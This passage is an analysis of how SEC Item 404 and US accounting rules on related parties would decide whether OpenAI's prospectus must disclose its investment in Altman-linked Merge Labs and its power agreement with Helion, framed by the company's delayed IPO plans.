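OpenAI's stock market listing has been pushed back since June. In September, the company ruled out a 2026 listing, The National reported in *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). In November, Brockman said he expected the company to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reported that the new target was the first half of that year. OpenAI had not published a prospectus by the start of December, so investors still had no official account of Merge Labs.

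When OpenAI does publish one, the main rule on insiders' deals will be Item 404 of the SEC's Regulation S-K. It requires a company to disclose any deal it takes part in that exceeds $120,000 and in which a "related person" has a direct or indirect material interest. Related persons include directors, executive officers, owners of more than 5 percent of the company's voting shares, and their immediate families. The company must name the person, explain the interest and give the approximate value of both the deal and the interest.

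An interest is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. That depends on how much the interest matters to the person who has it, how the parties to the deal are connected, and how much money is involved. A prospectus usually has to cover the last three financial years, so one published in the first half of 2027 would normally go back at least to January 2024.

Item 404 would almost certainly require OpenAI to disclose its power agreement with Helion, since Altman owns a large part of the supplier. OpenAI would not have to disclose the $500 million investment it refused, because the rule covers only deals that a company has made or is still considering. The attorneys general went beyond the rule by asking for rejected deals too.

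### How Merge Labs could stay out of the prospectus

OpenAI's investment in Merge Labs certainly exceeded Item 404's $120,000 threshold, but it is less clear whether Altman's interest in it counts as material. Item 404 excludes an interest that arises only from being a director of the other company, owning shares in it, or both. The exclusion for shares applies only if all the related persons together own less than 10 percent of the company.

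| Altman's interest in Merge Labs | Would OpenAI have to disclose the investment? |
|---|---|
| A board seat and no shares | Probably not |
| A board seat and shares, with OpenAI's related persons owning less than 10% in total | Probably not |
| A board seat and 10% or more of the shares | Almost certainly |
| Substantial pay for work other than being a director | Probably |

Under the 10 percent limit, Altman could own 9.9 percent of Merge Labs, worth about $84 million if the company was valued at $850 million after the round, and OpenAI's investment might still fall within the exception. An equal founder's share, about 12 percent, would exceed the limit. So if the prospectus doesn't mention Merge Labs, that wouldn't prove that Altman owns no shares.

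Under the exception, OpenAI might not have to disclose an investment of tens of millions of dollars in a startup that its chief executive co-founded. Yet if it paid a director's sister $130,000 for consulting work, it would have to disclose the payment, because she is a close relative and the money is hers.

Even if Altman has no shares, a critic could argue for disclosure on the grounds that his interest arises not only from his board seat but also from his friendships and ambitions. OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the rule requires the interest's dollar value, and that friendships and ambitions have no dollar value. The lawyers' reading is probably more likely to prevail, though OpenAI could still disclose the investment voluntarily.

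The same gap would affect how OpenAI handles later deals with Merge Labs. The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq both require a listed company's audit committee, or another independent group of directors, to review related-party transactions, but both define these as transactions the company must disclose under Item 404. If OpenAI bought more Merge Labs shares after listing, the exchange's rule might not require a review, though OpenAI's own policy could be stricter.

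The prospectus should at least make that policy clearer. Item 404 requires a company to describe how it reviews related-person deals, including which deals the policy covers, who reviews them, what standard they apply and whether the policy is in writing. Investors could then see whether the policy covers deals with a company in which an executive has a board seat but no shares.

These requirements may change before OpenAI goes public. Bracy wrote in July that the SEC was proposing to require less disclosure in higher-valued IPOs, and OpenAI's would be one of the largest ever.

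### What the accounts might add

A prospectus also contains audited accounts, and the accounting rules define related parties differently, with no $120,000 threshold and no exception for directorships. The test under US accounting standards is mostly whether one side can significantly influence how the other is run, or whether a third party has enough influence over both to stop one from fully pursuing its own interests. Altman runs OpenAI and is one of only five or six directors of Merge Labs, so an accountant could reasonably treat the companies as related even if he owns no stake.

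OpenAI's own stake could also make the two companies related parties. Accountants usually presume that an investor with at least 20 percent of a company's voting shares has significant influence over it. If the reported $850 million valuation is post-money, a 20 percent stake would have cost OpenAI $170 million, about two-thirds of the $252 million round. If it is pre-money, the same stake would have cost about $220 million, leaving only about $32 million for Bain Capital, Gabe Newell and everyone else. That seems unlikely if Bain led the round.

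Accountants presume that an investor with less than 20 percent of a company does not have significant influence over it, unless other evidence shows that it does. Such evidence includes a board seat, a role in making policy, large transactions between the companies, shared managers, or dependence on the investor's technology. OpenAI has the right to appoint a board observer and has promised to help build AI models for Merge Labs. If Merge Labs came to rely on those models, the case for treating the two companies as related would be stronger. The type of shares also matters, because preferred shares do not always count in the same way as ordinary ones.

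OpenAI could still leave the deal out of its accounts if it was too small to be material. Even the whole $252 million round was about 0.03 percent of the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in 2026. But auditors also consider the nature of a deal, and a chief executive's involvement is a reason to examine even a small one more closely. If OpenAI did include the investment, it might appear only as an amount paid to a company with a shared director, because accounting rules require the other company's name only when readers need it to understand the relationship.
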